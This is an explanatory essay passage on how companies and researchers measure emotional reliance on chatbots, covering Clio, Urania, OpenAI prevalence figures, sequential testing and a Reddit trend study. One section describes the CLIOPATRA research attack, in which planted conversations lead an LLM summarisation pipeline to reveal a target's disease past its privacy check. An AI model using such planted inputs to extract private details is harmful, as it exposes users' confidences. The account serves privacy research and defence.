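9. Claude proposes broader categories and assigns the groups to them, so an analyst can start with a few dozen categories and work down to thousands of groups.

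Anthropic keeps *k* secret because someone running many fake accounts could use it to work out how much activity would go unnoticed. The researchers estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so a company could afford to do it often.

### How accurate the groups are

Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand and judged 96% accurate. In a review of 5,904 group assignments, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in the group Clio had assigned. The researchers also generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%.

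In that test, the researchers gave Clio the 20 correct topics and had it match its groups to them. The result shows that a known topic can usually still be identified after the summarising and grouping, but not that Clio would detect a use nobody had listed. When Clio had to create its own categories, most were sensible, though it put many questions about geopolitics in a category that also covered fixing technology.

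The accuracy figures also apply only to what conversations are about. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing them for questions about users' emotional state, which the original tests did not cover. Anyone using Clio to look for emotional reliance would need to run new tests first.

The most common fault in the summaries was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations about several things. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude's website cover several topics, yet each goes into only one group. If the woman had begun by asking about a tax form, Clio might have put her whole conversation in a group about tax.

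The researchers used a model to score the material at each stage for private information. About 10% of raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The paper gives the sample size as 5,000 conversations in the text but 25,000 in a table. The scoring model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but those did not include deliberate attempts to fool it.

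### What Anthropic runs and publishes in 2026

Anthropic's most regular publication of this kind is its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The March 2026 edition used 1 million conversations from one week in February, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. By June, the company was sampling some conversations every day, according to its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and emotional support was among the uses that grew. Requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m. Daily sampling makes it easier to date a sudden change, such as one that follows a model update.

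Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which outside groups designed their own studies. The participants were groups at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis and shared only the grouped results, which it later made public.

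The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude. Its early results link warmth from Claude with more positive feelings in users, but do not show which came first. Anthropic withheld the results for one of the group's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. The researchers could not have checked this because they never saw the conversations.

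### Grouping and classifiers

A classifier is a program that labels each conversation as belonging to a category or not. It can count a known use week after week, but someone has to define the category first. Disproportionality analysis and incident databases have the same limitation. Grouping conversations can at least partly overcome it.

In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, the group led staff to a network of automated spam accounts, which Anthropic removed. Staff also ran Clio after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because they doubted they had foreseen every problem.

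Grouping can also show where a classifier fails. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared the ratings with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers often flagged harmless job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

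But the grouping still depends on the question an analyst chooses. If Clio is set up to identify the task the user wants done, it will group conversations by task. It would probably have filed Allan Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT under mathematics, since that appeared to be the subject. To find emotional reliance, an analyst would have to think of asking what the person gets from the conversation.

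Such questions can also lead the model to report patterns that are not there. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked for each user's attitude to running and might infer that someone who wants book recommendations prefers sitting down and therefore dislikes running. If asked about emotional needs, it could likewise interpret a request for a soup recipe as a search for comfort. Anthropic advises letting the model answer "nothing notable". It also warns that the naming instructions favour clear descriptions of harm, so a group's name may sound worse than most of its conversations are.

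Group sizes are unreliable for measuring trends because two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic recommends using classifiers to measure how common something is and open-ended grouping to see what it consists of. To track an unanticipated use, analysts would therefore group conversations, read the group descriptions, define a category and then build a classifier for it.

### How common emotional use appears to be

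In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three sensitive categories.

| Signs in conversations with ChatGPT | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

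The categories overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. For every 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people.

Broader categories of emotional use give higher but still low figures. OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* found that about 2% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. The same year, Anthropic used Clio to estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional, with companionship and role-play together making up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Anthropic's June 2026 report does not give a share for emotional support, so it can't show whether the figure has risen.

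These numbers are hard to compare because they are shares of different things. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. Of these, 990 have two conversations a week with five messages each, while ten talk to it every evening and send 100 messages each time. A company could truthfully report that those ten make up 1% of users, 3.4% of conversations or 41% of messages.

OpenAI's figure for messages (0.03%) is lower than its figure for users (0.15%) because it includes only the messages that show signs of attachment. The ratio is one fifth, so flagged users send, on average, one flagged message for every five messages of any kind that the average user sends. If the average user sends 20 messages a week, that is four flagged messages. The same person might also send hundreds of messages that the classifier doesn't flag, so the share of messages is a poor measure of how much attached people use ChatGPT.

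The share of people who show signs of attachment also depends on the period measured. If the weekly share is about 0.15%, the monthly share will be about the same if the same people show signs every week, but could approach 0.6% if different people do. Lasting dependence in a few people and bad weeks in many would look the same in a weekly figure.

### False alarms when a use is rare

As in drug screening, most flags may be false alarms when true cases are rare. Suppose 0.15% of 100,000 users are emotionally attached to a chatbot, and a classifier flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

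| | Attached | Not attached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | 999 | 1,134 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 98,851 | 98,866 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 flagged users, about 12%, are really attached. Specificity would have to reach almost 99.9% for half of the flags to be right. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

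An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can still estimate the true share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.01134 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ 0.89, or 0.15%. But the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity is 98.9% and the analyst assumes 99%, the estimate rises to 0.26%. OpenAI did not publish error rates with its October figures, and it warned that those figures could change materially as its methods improved.

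False alarms also hide growth. If the number of attached users doubled from 150 to 300, flagged users would rise by only 12%, from 1,134 to 1,267. Someone watching the raw count might dismiss that as noise.

If the classifier checks conversations one at a time, heavy users are also more likely to be falsely flagged at least once. With a specificity of 99% and independent errors, a programmer who has 50 ordinary conversations in a week has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. Heavy use and attachment would then appear to be linked even if they were not.

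A second, independent check on the flagged users, if it were as accurate as the first, would keep about 122 of the 135 real cases and only 10 of the 999 false ones. In practice, two similar models will tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist who is writing dialogue for a lonely character. Human reviewers may also disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Judging whether a stranger is too attached to a chatbot is unlikely to be any easier.

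### Small groups that stay hidden

Minimum group sizes protect the privacy of people in small groups, but they also hide new uses while few people have adopted them. Suppose a system shows analysts only groups with at least 1,000 users, and 500 people in the sample have begun using a chatbot to talk to an imitation of a dead parent. Analysts won't see this group unless they double the sample or wait for the use to spread. If the number of users doubled every four months, the minimum would delay discovery by four months.

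The 500 might also end up inside a larger group. Anthropic merges groups that are too small to publish, so some published groups combine different activities. If 2,000 other people were writing memorial speeches, the merged group might appear as "help with bereavement", a label that would not prompt anyone to look further.

Anthropic has not published Clio's minimums. Baselight, a data site that hosts a copy of some of Anthropic's economic data, lists minimums of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a US state, but these apply to geographical breakdowns, not to groups of similar conversations. OpenAI published results from its study of ChatGPT use only when they covered at least 100 users. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies for outside researchers, which will improve privacy but mean that new uses take longer to show up in the results.

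The limit affects outsiders more than the company. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs a version of Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Anthropic could therefore notice a small new use well before it became large enough to appear in published results.

### Differential privacy

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions, and nobody can prove that they always will. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It requires the published results to be almost as likely whether or not any one conversation was in the data. If *x* and *x*′ are two sets of conversations that differ by one, *M* is the analysis and *E* is any set of possible results, then:

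Pr[*M*(*x*) in *E*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*x*′) in *E*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If we ignore δ, including the midnight conversation can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely when ε = 0.1, 2.7 times when ε = 1, and 148 times when ε = 5. Unlike Clio's checks, the guarantee holds no matter what else an attacker knows.

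Analysts protect privacy by adding random noise. A simple count needs little noise because one conversation changes it by at most one. With the privacy parameter ε set to 1, a group of 500 might appear as 499 or 502. It is much harder to protect privacy when finding the groups and describing them in words.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google project, attempts to group conversations by use while protecting privacy. It adds noise when it chooses the central points of the groups and again when it counts their members, and it skips groups that look too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's description from the most frequent keywords, without seeing the conversations.

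The researchers compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on the same public conversations and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania captured.

| ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at ε = 10 to 300 at ε = 2. Even the strictest setting is not very strict, because the ε values of its separate steps add up to about 5. When a model compared descriptions from the two systems, it rated Urania's better in 62% to 70% of cases, but it scored both sets very low when it rated them separately.

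Losing topics matters much more than the quality of the remaining descriptions when the goal is to find unanticipated uses. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics disappeared, but they were probably small and unusual ones. The keyword list can also hide unanticipated uses. If it contained "advice" and "family" but not "companionship", Urania could not describe the midnight conversation accurately, no matter how many people had similar ones.

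Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to single conversations rather than to people. It weakens with each conversation a person contributes, so the most dependent users, who may talk to a chatbot every evening, would get the least protection.

Google has continued to develop the approach. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?*, a Google study from November 2026, presents Urania as the company's private method for analysing text prompts. *SHIP* (2026) introduces a newer method with a formal guarantee and tests it against Urania and several other methods.

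### An attack on Clio's summaries

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) strengthened the case for a formal privacy guarantee by showing that an attacker could extract private details from a copy of Clio. The researchers ran the copy on their own computers, using public conversations and artificial ones about medical problems. The attacker knew a target's age, sex and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to make Clio reveal the target's disease in a group description.

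When the copy ran on open Qwen models, the attack produced an answer for 65% of targets, and nearly all the answers were right. With Claude models, it produced an answer for only 17%, but all of them were right. The attack worked less often in larger samples. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it succeeded for 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. The automated privacy check did not flag any of the descriptions that revealed a disease.

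Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system possible but very impractical. An attacker would not know a study's dates or questions in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be selected in a random sample from an enormous number of others and get past human reviewers. Before releasing the data from its 2026 trial, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from it. They could not identify anyone, but they did link one group to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic intends to raise its minimum group sizes.

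Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit considered only an outsider working from published data, an assumption that excluded their kind of attack. They also argue that opening Clio to outside researchers means more people will know a study's design beforehand. The attack worked much less well on Urania, although Kairouz also co-wrote Urania and so has some stake in the comparison. At ε = 25, a very weak privacy guarantee, the share of correct answers fell to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models.

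No real user's details leaked in this research, but it shows that removing names and grouping conversations cannot guarantee privacy, and that models are bad at judging whether a description is safe to publish. The risk is serious for emotional conversations, because friends or relatives could recognise someone from very few details of what they confided.

### What separate conversations leave out

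Emotional reliance may develop over months, but Clio analyzes each conversation separately. A man might ask for recipes in January, complain about his job in March and talk to Claude every night by June. Clio could put these conversations in three ordinary groups without recording that they came from the same person. Each study in the 2026 trial also used a new sample, and Anthropic says it would have to reconsider the privacy risks before supporting research that followed people over time.

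Anthropic has partly worked around this. For its June report, it linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to up to 20 of each person's sessions. The sessions covered only a few weeks, and the survey was mainly about work. Anthropic also tells participants in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with summaries of their use and compare their answers across studies. A similar study of loneliness could follow the same volunteers for a year, although people who agree to this may differ from those who prefer privacy.

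The original Clio study excluded business customers and organisations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data. If a company ran a companion app on Claude under such an agreement, the people most likely to become attached would be missing from the sample. A study of Claude also can't show what happens on other chatbots, and people who depend on one may use several.

Conversations also leave out anything users never mention, such as a lost friendship, so Tamkin and colleagues recommend combining Clio with surveys and other research. Some studies, including work by OpenAI and MIT, have linked chat records to what people report about their lives.

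### The objection that this is surveillance

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor or a spouse. If a company uses software to read those conversations, sort them by emotional need and keep the results, it is watching its users, even if no employee sees a name. People who know about this monitoring may hold back, which could deprive them of support and would make the data less accurate.

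Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find Clio invasive and that such a tool could threaten civil liberties. They argue that the techniques were already in wide use, that the public benefits from knowing how people use AI, and that it is better to build Clio openly than in secret. Before publishing, they consulted civil society groups, whose concerns included government access to the data.

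The safeguards mostly limit who can see what. Only a few employees can access raw conversations, and analysts normally see groups of conversations rather than individual users. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* repeats these assurances for research, but also confirms that authorised staff can trace the results of safety investigations to individual accounts. The technology can be used for both research and surveillance, so the line between them depends on the company's rules.

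Company rules can change. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed Clio's lack of support for analysis by geography among its safeguards. By January 2026, Anthropic was publishing figures on Claude's use by country and region, as its *Economic Research* describes. Those figures are probably harmless, and the minimum sizes offer some protection, but a user who had relied on the earlier assurance would have been misled.

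Such safeguards reduce the risk that someone else will learn a user's secrets, but they do less for a person who objects to the analysis itself. Letting people opt out would respect that objection, but those who confide most in a chatbot may be the most likely to opt out, which would make the count of emotional use too low. An outside auditor with access to the system could at least check that a company looking for emotional reliance was not also using the results to find its most dependent customers and sell them more.

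## Tracking the growth of a use in public posts

Outsiders can't search a company's logs, but many people write publicly about what they do with chatbots. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, where users mourned GPT-4o in August 2025, opened the day after ChatGPT launched. An analyst could sort its posts by topic every week and look for growing uses. They would also need a way to tell real growth from chance, because frequent checks eventually turn up an apparent rise even when nothing has changed.

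### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if an analyst runs it once. If the analyst instead tests each week's posts separately for a year in which nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Pooling all the posts so far at each check lowers this chance because successive tests share data, but 50 such checks still produce a false alarm about a third of the time. If the checks never stop, a false alarm is certain eventually.

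A sequential test uses a stricter threshold so that the permitted false-alarm rate applies to the whole series of checks. One type works like a bet. Suppose 1% of posts used to be about therapy, and the analyst wants to know whether the share has risen above 1.05%. She starts with a stake of 1. Each post about therapy increases the stake by 98.95%, and each post about anything else reduces it by 1.05%. If the true share is 1.05%, the bet is fair because the gains and losses cancel out on average.

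A player who starts a fair game with 1 has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10, however long the game lasts. The analyst can therefore check after every post and raise an alarm when the stake reaches 10, and her overall risk of a false alarm stays at or below 10%. The general rule for updating the stake is:

new stake = old stake × [1 + λ(*x* − *m*)]

Here *x* is 1 for a post about therapy and 0 for any other, *m* is the limit being tested (0.0105), and λ is the size of the bet, which is 1 in the example. If the share has risen to 3%, the stake reaches 10 after roughly 220 posts. If it has risen to only 1.5%, the stake takes about 2,700 posts to reach 10, even with the best choice of λ. In practice, software adjusts λ as the posts come in.

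The strict guarantee makes the test slower. Dai, Gradu and colleagues shuffled the reports of myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination into 100 random orders. A betting test raised an alarm within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the orders. A test with only an approximate guarantee did so in all of them.

### Weekly monitoring of vaccines

Vaccine researchers have used sequential tests for about twenty years. The Vaccine Safety Datalink connects the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with organisations that insure and treat more than nine million people (Davis, 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*). Its records show who received a vaccine and who later became ill, so it doesn't depend on people submitting reports. In 2005 it began routinely monitoring new vaccines, using simple weekly counts from each organisation.

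Its first sequential test required researchers to choose in advance how large an increase in risk to look for, and that choice could reverse the result. Suppose they expect 100 seizures and observe 120. The data favour a 20% increase over no increase, but they favour no increase over a doubling, because 120 is much closer to 100 than to 200.

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, solved this problem with the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which uses whatever increase fits the data best. If *O* is the observed count and *E* the expected count, the score is:

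*O* × ln(*O*/*E*) − (*O* − *E*) if *O* is greater than *E*, and 0 otherwise

For 120 seizures against 100 expected, the score is about 1.9. A single test at the 5% level would raise an alarm at about 1.35, but MaxSPRT's threshold is higher. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to set it. A computer simulates the whole monitoring period for a harmless vaccine up to a million times and records the highest score in each run. The threshold is the lowest score that no more than 5% of the runs exceed.

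The monitoring found a problem with a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, which went on sale in 2005. Children who received it had seizures, nearly all caused by fever, about twice as often as children who received the chickenpox vaccine separately (relative risk 1.98, 95% interval 1.43 to 2.73). After further analyses confirmed the result, the CDC recommended separate vaccines for the first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months, unless a parent preferred the combination.

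MaxSPRT has also done well on drugs whose effects were already known. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of the method on six years of records from about eight million insured people. MaxSPRT detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs included as controls.

But sequential tests protect only against chance. When Davis and his colleagues tried out their system on old data, the original whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier trials had led them to expect the opposite. The insurers had become better at recording seizures over the years, which made the newer vaccine look worse. After the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

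Schuemie and colleagues found a similar problem in records of swine flu vaccination from 2009 and 2010. They chose 93 conditions that the vaccine was not believed to cause, such as a bruised toe. These conditions still tended to appear more common in vaccinated people than in patients from the previous year. Correcting for this bias made more difference than correcting for repeated checks. Forum posts can mislead in the same way, because who posts and why can change while use of the chatbot does not.

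### The rise of therapy and attachment posts

Dai, Garcia and colleagues collected 137,154 r/ChatGPT posts from December 2022 to November 2025, leaving out deleted posts, very short ones and those with fewer than two comments. The posts came from 89,346 people, most of whom posted only once. Only 32 posted more than 50 times, so a few very active users can't account for the trends.

The researchers used software to find topics in the posts without giving it a list to look for. One program turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Clio uses. Another program, called a sparse autoencoder, then learned 128 features that could reconstruct these numbers, using no more than four features for any one post. A language model gave each feature a name, such as "programming" or "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy". The researchers removed 42 features that were too general,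 too rare, or about images and product releases, then had a language model label every post using the remaining 86 as topics. Two simpler methods also produced a topic about therapy, so finding it didn't depend on using a sparse autoencoder.

Most topics about ordinary uses declined as a share of posts. Programming fell from 5.0% in January 2023 to 1.6% in November 2025, and education fell from 5.1% to 1.2%. The researchers suggest that people stopped writing about these uses as they became routine. The share of posts on most emotional topics grew.

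| Topic | January 2023 | Later share | Change in fitted trend | Upturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% (November 2025) | × 5.1 | 13 May 2024 |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) | × 4.8 | 13 May 2024 |
| Poetic language, mostly written by AI | 1.0% | 6.8% (April 2025) | × 3.2 (weaker evidence) | 30 July 2024 |
| Romantic relationships with AI | 0.4% | 0.9% (November 2025) | × 3.0 | None |
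| Giving ChatGPT a name | 0.5% | 1.4% (April 2025) | × 2.3 | None |
| AI consciousness | 1.5% | 2.8% (April 2025) | × 1.2 (not significant) | 30 July 2024 |
| Stories of ChatGPT's positive impact | 2.8% | 3.1% (January 2025) | × 0.86 (not significant) | 13 May 2024 |

The fourth column comes from a straight line fitted to each topic's share over time, so it doesn't exactly match the two monthly shares. Where a topic peaked before the end of the study, the third column gives the peak, and the fitted line stops at about that point. The forum had a median of 107 posts a day, so a 3.0% share is only about three posts a day.

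Therapy and attachment were largely separate topics. The study found 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about attachment, but only 364 about both. Posts about therapy alone often mentioned anxiety or trauma, and 20% of them told a story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 4.9% of posts about attachment alone. Posts about attachment more often described ChatGPT's personality, and 6.6% of them complained that its quality had recently declined, compared with 1.0% of posts about therapy. Someone monitoring emotional reliance should therefore track the two topics separately, because a single measure could rise either because more people felt helped or because more had become attached to a particular model.

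### How strong the link to GPT-4o is

Both main topics in the table turn upwards on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. The match is less exact than it looks, because the researchers allowed the trend to change only on the dates of twelve major releases. The allowed dates on either side were 10 January and 30 July 2024. If therapy posts had started rising in late April, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory for personal details, the method would probably still have dated the change to 13 May.

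The researchers also repeated the analysis on 100 random resamplings of the posts. The bend at GPT-4o's release appeared in 79 of them for therapy and 63 for attachment. This is reasonable evidence of an upturn around the middle of 2024, but weak evidence about its cause. Dai and colleagues write that GPT-4o appears to have driven much of the growth, though they make no formal causal claim.

A topic's share can also rise because other topics shrink. If the number of therapy posts had stayed the same, the forum's total would have had to fall by 77% to raise their share from 0.7% to 3.0%. The researchers report that changes in the total did not follow the emotional trends. A change in the forum's rules in mid-2024 probably reduced posts about users' own projects, but their share fell only from 4.2% to 1.7%. Removing that many posts would have raised the therapy share by less than 0.1 percentage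 points.

The mix of posts within some other topics also changed. Among posts about repeated use of ChatGPT, the share that contained personal or emotional disclosures rose from 16% before GPT-4o to 28.8% afterwards. Among stories of positive impact, the share about mental health rose from 14% to 41%, while the share about productivity stayed at 23%. A fall in posts about programming or education could not easily have caused these changes.

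Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy can increase without any increase in the use itself. People post about things that are new, surprising or upsetting, and may also post to join an argument. One of the study's sample posts, which the researchers wrote to represent real ones, defends people who use ChatGPT for therapy against those who shame them. A news story could prompt many such posts even if nobody new had started using ChatGPT this way. A 2026 study by Chowdhury and Garimella, which Dai and colleagues cite, provides better evidence of growth in use. It examined conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and also found that emotional engagement grew over time.

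### How PuLSE raises alerts

The analysis so far used all three years of posts at once. Dai and colleagues designed a monitoring method called PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation) to find out whether someone could have noticed the rise as it happened. PuLSE processes posts in date order and runs two kinds of betting test.

The first test checks whether the current topics still describe what people are posting. The sparse autoencoder rebuilds each new post's embedding from these topics, and the error shows how badly they fit the post. If the test finds that the error has risen more than 5% above its original level, the software learns a new set of topics from all the posts so far. The expected proportion of unnecessary alerts in this test is at most 10%.

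The second test checks for growth in topics the analyst has chosen to follow. It raises an alert when there is enough evidence that a topic has become more than 5% more common than in the past. The chance of any false alert across the whole list is at most 10%, so each topic needs stronger evidence when the list is longer. In the bet described earlier, the stake must reach 10 if the analyst follows one topic, 30 for three topics and 640 for 64. The analyst can add a topic at any time, because the test for that topic uses only posts made after it was added.

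In the trial, the software learned its first 64 topics from posts up to 23 March 2023. It learned new sets in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. The changes between sets were mostly mundane. For example, topics about ChatGPT plugins and low-quality AI content appeared, and a topic about Google's Gemini replaced one about its predecessor, Bard.

The researchers then picked topics related to emotional use and ran the growth test on them. The table shows when the test would have raised an alert, depending on how many topics the analyst was following. Each test started soon after the software learned its set of topics.

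| Topic | Topic set | One topic | Three topics | 64 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | March 2023 | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Gratitude towards ChatGPT | September 2023 | 25 October 2024 | 12 November 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
| Medical and psychological advice | September 2023 | 19 December 2024 | 19 February 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| AI consciousness | September 2023 | 1 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 7 May 2025 |
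| Reliance on AI as a therapist or confidant | April 2024 | 20 October 2024 | 29 October 2024 | 17 December 2024 |
| Spirituality and metaphysics | April 2024 | 8 March 2025 | 11 April 2025 | 29 May 2025 |

Dai and colleagues emphasise 29 October 2024, the date they get by assuming three topics. It falls almost six months before the sycophantic update of April 2025.

### Whether anyone could have had the alert in October 2024

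The researchers chose the therapy topic by hand in 2026, when they already knew the outcome. An analyst in 2024 would have seen 64 topics with no indication of which would matter. The topic of gratitude towards ChatGPT would have produced an alert at about the same time as therapy, but the researchers concede that it might not have seemed important. Following every topic would have avoided the choice and delayed the therapy alert only to 17 December, but it would also have produced alerts on other subjects. Sixteen topics rose significantly by the study's own test for long-run change, and only four of them concerned emotional use. Posts about AI hallucinations rose eightfold, more than posts about therapy.

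On the other hand, someone could have chosen therapy in 2024 without extraordinary foresight. OpenAI's safety document had warned about emotional reliance that August. The first set of topics, from March 2023, also included one about using ChatGPT as a therapist, although nobody had asked the software to look for it, and an attentive reader could have picked it out. Like Clio, PuLSE can suggest a category, which disproportionality analysis and classifiers cannot do.

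The result also depended on how well the software had captured the topic. With the first set, the test never raised an alert about therapy, even when that was the only topic it followed. Dai and colleagues think this version of the topic was too weak or did not match the way people later wrote about therapy. An analyst who kept using it would have taken the lack of alerts as reassurance. In the September 2023 set, the closest topic was medical and psychological advice, and following it alongside two others would have delayed the alert until February 2025. Only the April 2024 set produced the October date, and the software happened to learn that set a few weeks before GPT-4o came out.

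A live monitor would also have worked with different data. The researchers excluded posts that people had since deleted, and they updated the comment counts in January 2026. People may be especially likely to delete posts about their mental health. In October 2024, some of the deleted posts would still have been visible, and the newest posts would not yet have had two comments. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests usually assume data from earlier checks will not change. The language model that named the topics was also not available until April 2025, though an older one could probably have recognised posts about therapy.

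The alert's lead over other sources was modest. Dai and colleagues cite a Washington Post article about AI therapy from 25 October 2024, four days before the alert. Such articles could not show whether the use was growing. The alert would have added evidence of growth, but not of its size. With a tolerance of 5%, the test can respond to a lasting rise from 1% of posts to just over 1.05%.

The trial therefore shows that an analyst who was already concerned about people using AI for therapy, and who had a good set of topics, could have confirmed by late 2024 that this use was growing on the forum. It does not show how often PuLSE would find a use that nobody suspected, or how many trivial alerts would come with each important one. The researchers now run a public website that applies their methods to new posts daily. It could provide a fairer test if they recorded each alert, and the topics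 they were following, before anyone knew which uses were important.

A company could run the same tests on its own conversation logs, which would avoid Reddit's bias towards young, male, white and educated users. This would also help with a problem in Clio, where two runs on the same data produce different groups, because PuLSE keeps the same topics until they stop fitting. Each topic's share can then be compared from week to week.

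### Whether a small share of messages means a minor use

Emotional use is rare by OpenAI's count. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the study covered 1.5 million conversations, at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

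Yet emotional engagement appeared in at least 30.5% of the complaints Dai and colleagues studied after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. They see this as some evidence that emotional use matters more than its share of messages suggests.

| | 1.9% | 30.5% |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Messages about relationships or personal reflection | Complaints that involved emotional engagement |
| Out of | All messages in a representative sample | 1,332 complaints on r/ChatGPT about GPT-5, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations |
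| Period | Up to July 2025 | 7 to 14 August 2025 |
| Who has most influence on it | People who send many messages | People upset enough to post |

OpenAI's records are a much better guide to how people use ChatGPT than forum posts, which can be badly misleading. In 2025, a Harvard Business Review article ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI, based on posts from sites such as Reddit and Quora, but OpenAI's records contradicted that ranking.

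But the 1.9% leaves out some emotional use. The classifier assigned each message to exactly one of 24 topics, so a question about sleeping badly after a divorce might have counted as health advice. Emotional use can also grow while its share stays the same. If the total number of messages quadruples and the emotional share stays at 1.9%, people are sending four times as many emotional messages.

The 30.5% figure depends on a broad definition. Only 164 of the 406 complaints it includes were labeled as therapy or attachment. The researchers found the other 242 by dividing two kinds of complaint into smaller topics, such as grief over lost conversations and criticism of emotional limits on the models. With the two original labels alone, the share would be 12.3%.

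Comparing the complaints with all posts in the forum also gives a smaller gap. Over the three years, about 3.5% of posts carried at least one of those two labels, so emotional use was about three and a half times as common among the complaints as among all posts. It was a little under twice as common when compared with the later shares in the table of emotional topics (3.0% for therapy and 3.8% for attachment). Both comparisons are fairer than comparing 30.5% of complaints on Reddit with 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT, which makes emotional use look 16 times as common among the complaints.

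Even the smaller gap supports the researchers' main point that frequency is a poor measure of importance. A family may call an ambulance once in ten thousand phone calls, and that call can matter more than all the others. The importance of a use depends on how many people it affects and how strongly, and its share of messages is only a rough guide to the number of people. The complaints show that some people felt the loss strongly, but not how many others felt the same and never posted. Before removing a model, a company could learn more about both by asking a random sample of users what they use it for and how much they would miss it.

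## Surveys, experiments and chat records on whether emotional reliance does harm

A company that knows how many people rely on its chatbot for comfort may still not know whether the chatbot is harming them. Heavy users often say they are lonely, but many may have been just as lonely before they started. Surveys, experiments and chat logs deal with this problem in different ways, which is partly why their results differ.

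### Confounding by indication

People who take sleeping pills sleep worse than people who don't, mainly because good sleepers have no reason to take them. Drug researchers call this confounding by indication, in which a product falsely appears harmful or helpful because the people who choose it already have a problem.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely. Over the next year, 30% of the lonely people and 5% of the others become depressed. A chatbot has no effect on anyone's mood, but 40% of the lonely people use it heavily, compared with 10% of the others.

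| | Heavy users | Of whom became depressed | Other people | Of whom became depressed |
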